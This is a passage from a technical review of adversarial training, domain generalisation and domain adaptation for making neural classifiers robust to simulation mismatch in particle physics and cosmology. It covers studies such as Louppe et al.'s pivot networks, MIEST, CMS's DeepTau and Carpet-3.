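A conditioned network adjusts its response to the nuisance parameter. The opposite strategy is to train a network whose response does not depend on the parameter at all. Statisticians call a quantity a pivot if its distribution is the same for every value of the unknown nuisance parameters. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, showed how to train a classifier whose score $s$ comes close to this condition,

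$$p(s\,|\,\theta) = p(s\,|\,\theta')\quad\text{for all } s,\ \theta \text{ and } \theta'.$$

Physicists can also impose the condition within a class, for example on background events only. If it holds for signal and background separately, a wrong $\theta$ can't change the shape of either histogram, though it can still change the total number of events.

In the two-feature example, the score $x_1 + w x_2$ has mean $1+wb$ for signal events. This depends on the unknown strength $b$ unless $w=0$, so an invariant classifier of this kind has to ignore the second feature. Its accuracy is then the 84.1% calculated earlier, whether or not the simulation is right. Dropping the feature by hand would give the same result here, but a real nuisance parameter usually affects many features, and physicists don't know in advance which combinations it doesn't affect.

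### How the adversary works

Louppe and colleagues find such combinations with a second network, the adversary, which estimates $\theta$ from the classifier's score. If $\theta$ is a label for which of several programs produced the event, the adversary outputs a probability for each program. If $\theta$ is continuous, the adversary outputs a probability density, such as a sum of Gaussians whose means, widths and weights depend on the score.

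Let $\phi$ be the weights of the classifier and $\psi$ those of the adversary. Their losses are averages over the simulated events,

$$L_f = -\bigl\langle \log p_\phi(y|x)\bigr\rangle,\qquad L_r = -\bigl\langle \log p_\psi(\theta|s)\bigr\rangle.$$

Training adjusts $\psi$ to lower $L_r$, and adjusts $\phi$ to lower

$$E = L_f - \lambda L_r.$$

The classifier can therefore lower $E$ either by separating signal from background better or by making $\theta$ harder to estimate. A fully trained adversary's loss is highest exactly when the score is independent of $\theta$, because the adversary can then only guess. For two equally common variants, this maximum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

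With alternating updates, one training step has two parts:

1. Take a batch of simulated events with known $\theta$ and compute their scores. Keep the classifier fixed and change the adversary's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the true $\theta$. Repeat this several times with new batches.
2. Take another batch and keep the adversary fixed. Change the classifier's weights in the direction that lowers $E$.

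Suppose 60% of the events with a score near 0.8 come from Herwig and 40% from Pythia. The first part moves the adversary's output at 0.8 towards these proportions. The second part pushes the scores of Herwig events away from 0.8 and those of Pythia events towards it, as far as the classification loss allows. Over many steps, the proportions even out.

Gradient reversal does both parts in a single pass. A special layer between the two networks leaves the score unchanged on the way forward. On the way back, when the software computes how each weight affects the losses, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$. With a step size $\eta$, the updates are

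$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_r}{\partial\psi},\qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_f}{\partial\phi} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_r}{\partial\phi}\right).$$

Gradient reversal is simpler to program, but it updates the adversary only once for each update of the classifier, so the adversary may lag behind. Ghosh and Nachman found that training with gradient reversal became more stable when they multiplied the adversary's gradient by 10.

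Louppe and colleagues did not prove that a finite number of updates leads to the ideal solution. A high adversary loss does not prove invariance either, because an adversary that is too small or badly trained also has a high loss. Physicists therefore need to compare the score histograms of the simulation variants after training.

### When invariance costs accuracy

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the classifier gives up for invariance. Suppose a change in the classifier's parameters would raise $L_f$ by 0.05 and $L_r$ by 0.10. The change lowers $E$ by 0.05 when $\lambda=1$, so training tends to make it, but raises $E$ by 0.04 when $\lambda=0.1$, so training tends not to.

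No trade-off is necessary if one of the classifiers with the lowest possible $L_f$ is also a pivot, because adversarial training then only has to select it from among equally good ones. But if the nuisance parameter changes where the best boundary between signal and background lies, no classifier can be both optimal and invariant. A classifier that minimizes $L_f$ is also optimal only for a mixture of variants. Louppe and colleagues regard conditioned networks as statistically more powerful, though harder to build and calibrate.

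Their toy example has such a conflict. Background events cluster around the point $(0,0)$ and signal events around $(1,1+\theta)$, where $\theta$ follows a standard normal distribution. After ordinary training, the classifier's scores depended strongly on $\theta$. Adversarial training changed how the classifier used the vertical coordinate, which made the score distributions nearly the same for different values of $\theta$. The classification loss first rose and then fell part of the way back, but the combined loss stayed above the value that an optimal pivot would have reached.

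Louppe and colleagues then applied the method to jets from W bosons, with ordinary jets as the background. The nuisance parameter was pile-up, the extra particles from other proton collisions at the same moment. One variant had no pile-up, and the other had an average of 50 extra collisions overlapping with each event. They describe this as an extreme case. The adversary used only background events, because the aim was to test whether the data contained anything besides background.

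They chose $\lambda$ to maximize the expected significance of a signal, including the systematic uncertainty, in a sample with 1,000 background and 100 signal events before any cut on the classifier score. Without the adversary, the best cut gave a significance of about 7, whether they trained on events without pile-up or on both variants. With $\lambda=10$ it gave about 7.8, so a less accurate classifier made the search more sensitive. With $\lambda=500$ the significance fell again because the network lost too much accuracy.

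### Three methods that did not beat a plain network

In *Systematic aware learning*, Estrade, Germain and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result with the tau energy scale. They used the ATLAS events from the public Higgs challenge to compare a plain neural network with one trained adversarially, one trained on mixed variants, and one trained with tangent propagation.

Tangent propagation penalizes the size of $\partial s/\partial\theta$, the rate at which an event's score changes with the nuisance parameter $\theta$. Physicists can estimate this derivative by shifting the event slightly and computing the score again. The method needs only the original simulated events and these small shifts, whereas adversarial training needs events from across the range of $\theta$.

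The team tested every network on events with the energy scale shifted by 3%. If a cut on the score keeps $s_0$ signal and $b_0$ background events in the original simulation, and $s_\theta$ and $b_\theta$ in the shifted one, the relative uncertainty on the signal strength is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_0+b_0}{s_0^2}+\left(\frac{s_\theta+b_\theta-s_0-b_0}{s_0}\right)^2}.$$

The plain network had the smallest uncertainty near the best cut. The adversarial network and the one trained on mixed variants performed about the same, and tangent propagation did worst.

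The team first suspected a selection cut. The analysis keeps only events whose tau energy is above 22 GeV, and no change to the classifier can stop a shift from moving events across that threshold. Networks that used only the 21 features unaffected by the shift still had a systematic error, which vanished when the team removed the cut. But the plain network remained the best without the cut too, so the cut was not the main reason it did best.

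The adversary probably had too little signal to learn from. Even with all the features and a shift of 10%, a network trained to separate shifted from unshifted events classified at most 55% of them correctly. If it gave its chosen class a probability of 55% for every event, its loss would be 0.688, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Hiding the shift completely would then lower $E$ by only $0.005\,\lambda$. A shift that is nearly undetectable in single events can still matter in a count of many thousands. Estrade and colleagues note that earlier successes with the method involved nuisance parameters that the network could read directly or estimate from its inputs.

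Tangent propagation and mixed training made the scores more stable over the entire data set, but not for the events that mattered, the small, pure sample that the best cut keeps. Estrade and colleagues suggest applying the penalty only to events likely to pass the cut, or training directly on the final uncertainty.

### Signal models in Higgs decays to W bosons

Adversarial training worked much better where the variants differed strongly. In *Model Independent Measurements of Standard Model Cross Sections with Domain Adaptation* (2023), Camaiani, Seidita and colleagues simulated a measurement of how often two W or Z bosons fuse into a Higgs boson, which then decays into two W bosons. Two neutrinos escape, so physicists cannot calculate the Higgs boson's mass from the visible particles and have to rely on a classifier.

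The classifier normally learns from signal events simulated according to the Standard Model. If the Higgs boson interacts differently with W and Z bosons, the particles emerge with different energies and angles, and the real signal has a different histogram of scores. A fit with the Standard Model histogram then returns the wrong rate. To prevent this, the team trained on seven signal models: the Standard Model, three models with only a non-standard interaction, and three mixtures. The adversary took the output of the classifier's second-to-last layer and estimated which model had produced each signal event.

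In the first of two event categories, the true signal strength for one non-standard model was 2.20. The ordinary classifier gave 1.04, so physicists would have concluded that the Standard Model was right. The adversarial classifier gave 2.22. Across all the models the team could test, the bias was roughly 20% to 80% with the ordinary classifier. With the adversarial one, it was mostly below 10% and reached 13% at most.

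If the Standard Model is correct, invariance brings no benefit, so this case shows how much precision it loses. The uncertainty on the signal strength grew from +0.55/−0.38 to +0.56/−0.39 in the first category and from +0.20/−0.17 to +0.22/−0.20 in the second. Camaiani and colleagues consider both changes compatible with the random error from their limited number of simulated events.

Training on all seven models was not enough by itself, because a network trained this way without an adversary still gave clearly different score distributions for them. The team also left one of the mixtures out of the training data for an adversarial network, and found that the network's scores for that mixture followed the same distribution as for the others. This was a fairly easy test, because the training data included both ingredients of the mixture, and the team warns that the result may be specific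 to this case. But they argue that a finite set of terms in the theory can describe any deviation from the Standard Model, so physicists could in principle include all the relevant ones.

No such list exists for errors in the parton shower and hadronisation. All seven signal models used Pythia for these steps, so the adversary had no examples of how another program would simulate them. The study also left out the detector.

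### The gap to a third program

Ghosh and Nachman tested what happens when the list of variants is incomplete. The background rejection of their small W-boson network differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. They trained an adversarial version of this network on both programs, with $\lambda=10$. The adversary also received each jet's true class, so it could detect differences between the two programs separately for W jets and background jets.

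The difference between Pythia and Herwig fell to about 20%, and the background rejection got worse overall. But the difference between Pythia and Sherpa, a program not used to train either network, was nearly the same as before. If real jets looked like Sherpa's, physicists who had only the other two programs would halve their estimate of the uncertainty even though the actual error would barely change.

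This happens because an adversary can only remove differences that exist between its training samples. Adversarial training can even make matters worse, as an invented example with three independent features shows. In program A, each feature has mean $+1$ for signal and $-1$ for background, with unit variance. In program B the second feature carries no information, and in program C the third carries none. The ordinary classifier, trained on A, adds up all three features. A classifier invariant between A and B uses only the first and the third.

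| Tested on | Ordinary classifier | Invariant between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Program B | 87.6% | 92.1% |
| Program C | 87.6% | 76.0% |

The gap between A and B disappears, but the gap between A and C doubles, because the invariant classifier depends more on the feature that C simulates differently. A physicist who had only A and B would estimate the uncertainty as zero.

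A continuous nuisance parameter caused the same problem. Ghosh and Nachman trained a network to separate events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets. Theorists calculate the rates of such processes as a series and stop after the first few terms, so the result depends on an arbitrary quantity, the factorisation scale, which would cancel in a complete calculation. Physicists usually halve and double this scale and take the change in the result as the uncertainty from the missing terms.

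To compare this estimate with a better calculation, Ghosh and Nachman deliberately used only the first term of the series, then simulated the single-top events again with the next term included. The ordinary network's background rejection was roughly 75 with the first term alone and about 15% lower with the next term included. They then trained an adversarial network with 16 values of the scale, between half and twice the usual one. Its sensitivity to the scale fell by at least a factor of two, but its performance also fell by roughly a factor of two, and the difference in performance between the two calculations stayed the same or grew.

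Ghosh and Nachman accept that invariance can reduce a genuine uncertainty if the nuisance parameter has a clear statistical meaning, as a measured energy scale does, and the classifier loses little by ignoring it. But they advise against removing differences between theoretical models, because those differences are often the only available indication of how wrong the models are. Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve the problem, since a fourth program could differ in another way. The danger is smaller if physicists measure the efficiencies in control regions, because they then no longer rely on the two-point comparison for the uncertainty.

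### Agreement across two simulated universes

Networks trained without an adversary in cosmology give similar reason for caution. CAMELS (Cosmology and Astrophysics with MachinE Learning Simulations) is a collection of thousands of simulated universes, made to train and test networks. Its suites use different codes and different models for processes too small to resolve, such as star formation and the energy that supernovae and black holes release into the surrounding gas. Each suite's main training set has 1,000 runs that vary the matter density $\Omega_m$, the clumpiness of matter $\sigma_8$ and four parameters for supernovae and black holes.

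In *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues (2021) trained a network on total-mass maps from the IllustrisTNG (TNG) simulation suite. On other TNG maps, its average error was 3.4% for $\Omega_m$ and 2.4% for $\sigma_8$. The errors were almost as small, at 3.9% and 2.6%, on maps from the SIMBA suite, which uses a different code and different models for gas and black holes. A network trained on SIMBA worked equally well on TNG.

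The team checked for trivial explanations. A network trained on simulations without gas and black holes failed on TNG, so their effect on the maps was not negligible. Blurring the maps made the original network's estimates less precise, so it was using the small scales, where those effects are strongest. They concluded that the network could extract information from small scales without depending on the details of the simulation.

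The conclusion did not hold for a third suite of simulations, ASTRID, which Ni, Genel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The CAMELS project*. They applied the TNG-trained network to maps from ASTRID, in which black holes have milder effects. The estimates of $\Omega_m$ were still correct, but those of $\sigma_8$ were biased. The same happened with another simulation, Magneticum. Ni and colleagues suspect that the network relied on complex features, possibly numerical artifacts, that TNG and SIMBA happen to share.

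Inspecting the maps would not have predicted the failure either. The network trained on TNG worked on SIMBA but failed on ASTRID, even though, for the same starting conditions, the mass maps from TNG and ASTRID resemble each other more than either resembles SIMBA's.

Ni and colleagues also tried maps of the gas temperature. Networks trained on these maps from TNG or SIMBA alone fail on the other suite, but a network trained on both suites worked well on both. On ASTRID, this network did better than networks trained on either suite alone, but clearly worse than it did on TNG and SIMBA, especially for $\sigma_8$.

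### MIEST

Training on several labelled domains so that a model works on one it has never seen is called domain generalisation. Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle*, combined this approach with an adversary in a network called MIEST (Model-Insensitive ESTimator). It compresses a map of neutral hydrogen into several hundred to a few thousand numbers, from which one part of the network estimates $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ and an adversary estimates which suite the map came from. The loss is

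$$J_1 + J_2 - \beta H + \gamma I.$$

$J_1$ is the squared error of the estimates, and $J_2$ makes the stated uncertainties match the actual errors. $H$ is the adversary's loss. The last term, $I$, measures how much information the compressed numbers retain about the map, so it penalizes keeping unnecessary details.

The team trained MIEST on TNG and SIMBA. Without the last two terms, a classifier could identify a map's suite from the compressed numbers with an AUC of 0.97. Adding them lowered the AUC to 0.53, close to chance. It also raised the error in $\sigma_8$ from 4.2% to 7.4% on TNG and from 4.9% to 7.9% on SIMBA, while the error in $\Omega_m$ rose only slightly.

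Jo and colleagues selected a network for its accuracy on the training suites. It reduced the error in $\Omega_m$ by 23% on ASTRID and 11% on a fourth suite, EAGLE, and the error in $\sigma_8$ by 47% and 29%, respectively. But results varied between training runs, and the average benefit over many networks was smaller. The table gives the average relative error in percent, with the spread between networks.

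| Parameter and unseen suite | Ordinary training | MIEST |
|---|---|---|
| $\Omega_m$, ASTRID | 15.7 ± 2.8 | 14.1 ± 2.6 |
| $\Omega_m$, EAGLE | 16.9 ± 2.0 | 17.9 ± 2.4 |
| $\sigma_8$, ASTRID | 14.5 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 0.5 |
| $\sigma_8$, EAGLE | 12.7 ± 1.0 | 11.8 ± 1.0 |

The bias of $\sigma_8$ improved most clearly, falling from 0.13 to 0.02 on ASTRID and from 0.09 to 0.02 on EAGLE. However, low bias alone doesn't show that a network is accurate. The true values are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1.0, so always guessing 0.8 would give no bias and an average relative error of 12.9%. The typical MIEST network is hardly more accurate than that on unseen suites, although the selected one is, with errors of about 11% and 9%. For $\Omega_m$, always guessing the middle value would give an error of 44%, so the networks do extract information about it.

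The test was also fairly favourable, because the training data included the most unusual suite and one similar to both unseen suites. Jo and colleagues found that SIMBA is the outlier among the four, while TNG, ASTRID and EAGLE are hard to tell apart.

Choosing how strongly to enforce the invariance is difficult too. As $\beta$ and $\gamma$ increased together, the errors on the unseen suites first fell and then rose, and they began to rise at lower values for $\Omega_m$ than for $\sigma_8$. The errors on the training suites don't show where these turning points are, because they only increase. Researchers could hold back one suite to find them, but the best setting for that suite may not be the best for the real universe.

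### Domain generalisation on the SDSS galaxy survey

In *Inferring Cosmological Parameters on SDSS via Domain-Generalized Neural Networks and Lightcone Simulations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to real galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS). They made 9,000 simulated galaxy catalogues with L-PICOLA, a fast, approximate code, and 18 with Gadget, which is slower but more accurate. They did not use the real survey data to train the network.

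They tried an adversary first, but it overfitted and the two codes remained distinguishable. They then used a loss that directly compares pairs of catalogues, one from each code:

$$L_{\text{SA}} = \sum_{i,j}\frac{\lVert g(x_i)-g(x_j)\rVert}{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of 16 numbers that the network computes just before its final estimate, and $y$ contains the true $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$. The denominator is small for two universes with similar parameters, so the loss is large if the network represents them differently. Unlike an adversary, this alignment loss needs no second network. Its weight rose gradually during training so that the network learned to estimate the parameters first.

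The simulations contain only dark matter, so the team also needed a method for placing galaxies in it. Abundance matching ranks galaxies and clumps of dark matter by mass and pairs them in order. The alternative was a fixed relation between galaxy mass and clump mass, taken from another survey. The table shows the estimates for the real survey, averaged over 25 networks, and the Planck satellite's values from the cosmic microwave background.

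| Galaxy recipe | Training | $\Omega_m$ | $\sigma_8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance matching | Ordinary | 0.357 ± 0.044 | 0.858 ± 0.045 |
| Abundance matching | With alignment | 0.339 ± 0.056 | 0.801 ± 0.061 |
| Fixed relation | Ordinary | 0.196 ± 0.021 | 0.705 ± 0.019 |
| Fixed relation | With alignment | 0.227 ± 0.035 | 0.743 ± 0.039 |
| Planck | – | 0.315 ± 0.007 | 0.811 ± 0.006 |

Alignment moved all four estimates closer to Planck's values but widened the uncertainties, by about 30% with abundance matching and by up to a factor of two with the fixed relation. Part of the uncertainty comes from differences between the 25 networks, which performed similarly on simulated test data but gave different estimates for the real survey. The network that worked best on the Gadget catalogues gave a much tighter result for abundance matching, $\Omega_m = 0.282 \pm 0.014$, but that uncertainty doesn't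 include the variation between networks.

Agreement with Planck is only indirect evidence, because nobody independently knows the real universe's parameters. A better check used 2,048 catalogues from another simulation method, MD-Patchy, with known parameter values of 0.307 and 0.829. With abundance matching, ordinary training gave 0.365 and 0.875, while alignment brought both estimates closer, to 0.327 and 0.822. However, MD-Patchy's developers had calibrated it on a simulation made with an earlier version of Gadget, so it was not entirely different from the training simulations.

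The choice of galaxy recipe affected the estimates of $\Omega_m$ more than alignment did. With alignment, the two recipes still gave values that differed by 0.112, whereas alignment shifted the estimates by only 0.018 and 0.031. Lee and colleagues had aligned the two gravity codes separately for each recipe, so they did not train the network to ignore the difference between recipes.

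## Domain adaptation with unlabelled real data

The networks in the previous section were trained only on simulations, and several failed on events from a simulation program not used in training. Domain adaptation adds unlabelled real events to the training. The network still learns its task from labelled simulated events, but training also discourages it from using features whose distributions differ between simulated and real events.

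Physicists can use domain adaptation without knowing what is wrong with the simulation or describing the error with a nuisance parameter. Carpet-3, an array of particle detectors in the Caucasus, records showers from cosmic rays, and its simulated showers differ from the real ones. The cause could be the physics of the shower, the mix of nuclei among the cosmic rays or the behaviour of old electronics. In *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks*, Dzhappuev, Dzaparova and colleagues (2026) could train their network against the total difference without knowing how much each of these contributes.

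### A bound on the error on real data

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, base the method on a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006. Let $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and target domains. Apart from terms that shrink as the samples grow,

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d + \beta.$$

Here $R_S$ is the error rate on simulated events, which physicists can measure. The distance $d$ describes how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart,

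$$d = 2\max_{h'}\bigl|P_S(h'(x)=1) - P_T(h'(x)=1)\bigr|,$$

where $h'$ runs over all classifiers of the chosen type. Physicists can estimate $d$ by training such a classifier to separate simulated from real events. If it is wrong for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, $d$ is roughly $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation.

The last term, $\beta$, is the smallest value of $R_S + R_T$ that any single classifier of this type can reach. Calculating it requires labels for the real events. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) points out that adaptation cannot succeed if $\beta$ is large.

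The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. Even if $\beta$ were zero and the domain classifier were right only 54% of the time, the bound would allow 16 percentage points more errors on real data than on simulation. But the theorem also holds for features that a network computes from an event, which suggests training the network to reduce $d$ by choosing features that look alike in both domains. The choice of features also changes $\beta$, however, by an amount that can't be measured from unlabelled events.

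In the two-feature example, the second feature has strength 2 in the simulation and $b$ in real data, and the network reduces each event to a weighted sum $x_1 + w x_2$. For both $b=0$ and $b=1$, the best classifier for which this sum has the same distribution in simulation and real data has $w=0$. If $b=0$, adaptation therefore raises the accuracy on real data from 67.3% to 84.1%. If $b=1$, it lowers the accuracy from 91.0% to 84.1%, because it discards a feature that was still useful.

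The worst case is $b=-2$, where the simulation exactly reverses the direction of the effect. Without labels, the second feature then looks the same in both domains, with one peak at $+2$ and one at $-2$, so the adversary cannot tell the domains apart if the network uses only this feature. Such a network also classifies 97.7% of simulated events correctly, so training leads to the use of this feature rather than the first. It classifies only 2.3% of real events correctly. The distance $d$ is zero, but $\beta$ is 1, because every classifier that is right about this feature in one domain is wrong in the other.

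### Matching the features

In a domain-adversarial network, the first layers compute features from each event, and two separate parts of the network use them to predict the label and the domain. A training batch typically contains equal numbers of simulated and real events. The classification loss uses only the simulated events. The domain loss uses both, and its gradient is reversed before it reaches the shared layers. The earlier adversaries acted on the final score, but this one acts on internal features, 32 of them in the Carpet-3 network. Matching the feature distributions across domains is a stricter condition than matching the score distributions, because it guarantees that the scores match too, while scores can match even when the features don't.

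The main alternative needs no second network. It adds a penalty for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distances between events within each sample with the distances between the samples. If $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the features of simulated and real events,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \langle k(z_S,z_S')\rangle + \langle k(z_T,z_T')\rangle - 2\langle k(z_S,z_T)\rangle,\qquad k(z,z') = e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/\gamma}.$$

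The brackets are averages over pairs of events. The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for two events with similar features and close to 0 for very different ones. If both samples follow the same distribution, a simulated and a real event are on average as similar as two events from the same sample, and the three terms cancel. The network minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\text{MMD}^2.$$

For one normally distributed feature with unit variance and $\gamma=4$, a shift of one standard deviation between the domains gives an MMD² of 0.17, but a shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives 0.002. The weight $\lambda$ may therefore have to be large. Karlberg, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tried values from 10 to 10,000 in *Domain Adaptation in Colliders*.

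The penalty avoids the competition between two networks that can make adversarial training unstable, but its sensitivity depends on the kernel's width. A wide kernel is barely sensitive to differences in fine detail, and a narrow one treats nearly all pairs as dissimilar. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) average over several widths in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, for this or a similar reason.

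### Early trials in particle physics

MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, was among the first to try the method. In *Reducing model bias in a deep learning classifier*, Perdue, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) wanted to avoid repeating the simulation with different parameters and retraining each time. Their network estimated the detector segment in which a neutrino had struck a nucleus. Real events have no labels, so the team used altered simulations as the target domain and hid their labels during training.

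In one test, the training simulation left out the collisions that newly produced particles undergo on their way out of the nucleus, which reduced the network's accuracy on events that included them. Adding an adversary and unlabelled events that included these collisions restored the accuracy and raised it slightly above that of an ordinary network trained on the correct simulation. The adversary also helped when the team changed the neutrino energies, although that change had hardly affected the ordinary network. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the additional events or the adversary's general effect on training, rather than from correcting the mismatch.

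CMS soon used real collisions for domain adaptation. *A deep neural network to search for new long-lived particles* (CMS Collaboration, 2019) describes a network that identifies jets from hypothetical particles that travel some distance before decaying. The network is also conditioned on the particle's assumed lifetime, which it takes as an extra input. CMS compared real and simulated scores in control regions with one or two muons, where it expected almost no such particles.

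Baalouch, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-Real Domain Adaptation For High Energy Physics*, returned to LHCb's contest on the tau decay to three muons. They trained the adversary on simulated and real events from the contest's control channel. The largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of the two sets of events fell from 0.19 to 0.06, below the contest's limit of 0.09, while accuracy fell from 88.1% to 84.0%. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come from recognising simulated events, which could raise a classifier's accuracy in this contest without helping it identify the decay.

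Without real labels, physicists can't choose the adversary's weight $\lambda$ by measuring accuracy on real data. In *Adversarial domain adaptation to reduce sample bias*, Clavijo, Glaysher and colleagues (2020) instead found the values of $\lambda$ that gave the smallest gap between the two domains' score distributions, then chose the one with the best performance on the source domain. They tested this method on the production of a Higgs boson with two top quarks, using two different simulations of the background as the domains. The chosen $\lambda$ also worked best on the target, where the AUC rose from 0.657 to 0.760, while the AUC on the source fell from 0.776 to 0.760.

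Clavijo and colleagues also report that the uncertainty from the choice of background model fell from 47% to 0.3% of the signal's share in the selected sample. They measured this uncertainty as the difference between the two simulations, which the adversarial training was meant to remove. Real events could still differ from both simulations by much more, as Sherpa's events did in Ghosh and Nachman's test.

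### DeepTau at CMS

About 65% of tau leptons decay to hadrons and a neutrino. The hadrons form a narrow jet, which physicists can confuse with an ordinary jet from a quark or gluon and sometimes with an electron or a muon. CMS separates these cases with a convolutional network called DeepTau. Its inputs are the particles around each tau candidate, sorted into two grids of cells, and 43 calculated quantities. It outputs probabilities for a tau, a jet, an electron and a muon. The score against jets is

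$$D_{\text{jet}} = \frac{y_\tau}{y_\tau + y_{\text{jet}}},$$

where $y_\tau$ and $y_{\text{jet}}$ are the probabilities for a tau and a jet.

*Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) explains why the previous version of the network, 2.1, needed replacing. It had trained only on simulated events, and the numbers of real and simulated candidates increasingly disagreed at high values of its score, $D_{\text{jet}}$, which matter most to analyses because the taus there are purest. Scale factors could correct the efficiency of a cut on the score, but they added uncertainty and left the shape of the score's distribution wrong, so analyses couldn't rely on the score itself as an input. CMS couldn't solve the problem by repairing or dropping a few bad inputs, because the mismatch involved combinations of many variables, and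 the imperfectly simulated ones were still useful.

To adapt the network, CMS needed a sample of real events with many genuine taus. It selected collisions from 2018 in which a Z boson appeared to have decayed to two taus, one of which then decayed to a muon and the other to hadrons. The selection required an isolated muon, a tau candidate of opposite charge and a version 2.1 score above 0.9. According to the simulation, 76% of the tau candidates in this control region are genuine.

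CMS trained version 2.5 in two stages. The network first learned to classify about 100 million simulated candidates. CMS then added a domain classifier as an adversary and continued the training. The classification loss still used the original simulated candidates, while the domain loss used real and simulated candidates from the control region. In the shared layers, the gradient of the classification loss had a weight of 1 and the reversed gradient of the domain loss had a weight of 10. CMS chose these weights by comparing the domain classifier's outputs for real and simulated candidates, while checking that the network still identified taus well.

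In the highest bin of $D_{\text{jet}}$, where more than 96% of candidates should be genuine taus, the difference between data and simulation fell from 17.4% to 0.9%. In most other bins, the two agreed within statistical uncertainties. This comparison used the same 2018 data set as the adaptation, so it is a favourable test.

The 2022 data were a harder test because the collision energy had risen from 13 to 13.6 TeV, the average number of simultaneous collisions had risen from 37 to 46, and the detector's performance had changed. CMS applied the network without retraining it. Some disagreement with the simulation remained, but in the highest bins it was appreciably smaller than without adaptation. CMS expects that adding the new data to the training would restore the agreement seen in the 2018 data.

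Adaptation reduced performance only slightly. At the same tau efficiency, version 2.5 accepts 30% to 50% fewer jets than version 2.1, mainly because of a larger, better balanced training set and better settings. For candidates above 100 GeV, however, it is slightly worse than version 2.1 at rejecting electrons and muons when the cuts are tight. CMS thinks adaptation is the likely cause, because some combinations of features that identify electrons and muons also differ between data and simulation.

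The evidence is strongest for genuine taus. Only about a quarter of the candidates in the control region are not genuine taus, so the adversary had much less information about how real and simulated jets differ. If the simulated control region had the wrong proportion of genuine taus, the adversary would also detect that as a mismatch. CMS still measures scale factors for the new version, and adaptation is meant to bring them closer to 1.

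### Cosmic rays at Carpet-3 and on the space station

The Carpet-3 team searched for gamma rays among 161,076 showers, nearly all of them from protons and heavier nuclei. Gamma-ray showers contain fewer muons. The team's network combines muon counts with the signals from 400 detectors, which it processes as a 20-by-20-pixel image.

At first, the domain classifier could recognise simulated showers by their energy, because the simulation contained far more high-energy showers than occur in nature. The team therefore built a separate sample of simulated protons with the same distribution of shower sizes as the real data, and used only this sample for the adaptation. They also increased the strength of the gradient reversal slowly from zero, so that the network could learn to recognise gamma rays before the reversal began to remove information.

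With adaptation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's score distributions for real and simulated data was about 15 times smaller than without it. (The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.) The resulting limits on diffuse gamma rays between 100 TeV and 10 PeV are among the strongest available.

The divergence is an average over all showers, but the limits depend on the few protons that look most like gamma rays. Dzhappuev and colleagues estimate the number of such protons from simulation, assuming that adaptation has made the false-positive rate the same in real data as in simulation. Below 1 PeV, they find more gamma-ray candidates than expected. They don't interpret the excess as a signal, because the simulation may not accurately reproduce which showers trigger the detector and pass reconstruction. Adapting the classifier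 can't correct such an error.

Liu and Formato (2026), in *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression*, wanted to measure phosphorus nuclei in cosmic rays with the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer (AMS), a particle detector on the International Space Station. Sulphur nuclei are much more common, and some turn into phosphorus when they hit material in the detector. To suppress this background, they trained a network on 80,000 simulated events of each kind and 160,000 real events. After training, the domain classifier could barely distinguish simulated events from real ones, with an AUC of 0.515 on its own training events (0.5 is chance).

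The top layer of the tracker measures a nucleus's charge before most of these reactions happen. The team kept this measurement out of the network's inputs, so they could use it to determine the background in real data before and after a cut on the network's score. Cuts that kept 80% to 90% of the phosphorus reduced the background's share by roughly 35% to 50%.

This is better evidence than agreement between two score distributions, because it measures the network's performance on real events. But Liu and Formato give no result for the same network without an adversary, so it is unclear how much the adaptation contributed. Some mismatch also remained, since the same threshold performed slightly differently on real and simulated events. For reactions above the top layer, where only simulation can estimate the background, Liu and Formato did not trust the adapted network's simulated performance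 and assigned an extra systematic uncertainty.

### Tests in which researchers know the answers

Researchers can measure accuracy in the target domain directly if they have labels for it and withhold them during training. Lalor and colleagues did this with gamma-ray spectra of 32 radioactive isotopes. They trained five networks on 1.4 million spectra from GADRAS, a fast simulation program, and adapted them to about 15,000 spectra from a real lanthanum bromide detector. In another test, they adapted networks to Geant4 simulations of mixtures of 55 isotopes. The table gives the accuracy on real spectra and, for the mixtures, a score that is 1 if the network gets every isotope's share right.

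| Network | Real, not adapted | Real, MMD | Real, adversary | Geant4, not adapted | Geant4, MMD | Geant4, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 0.743 | 0.895 | 0.879 | 0.623 | 0.592 | 0.649 |
| Convolutional network | 0.800 | 0.841 | 0.926 | 0.635 | 0.607 | 0.630 |
| Transformer, earlier design | 0.775 | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.630 | 0.659 | 0.690 |
| Transformer, linear embedding | 0.754 | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.653 | 0.667 | 0.691 |
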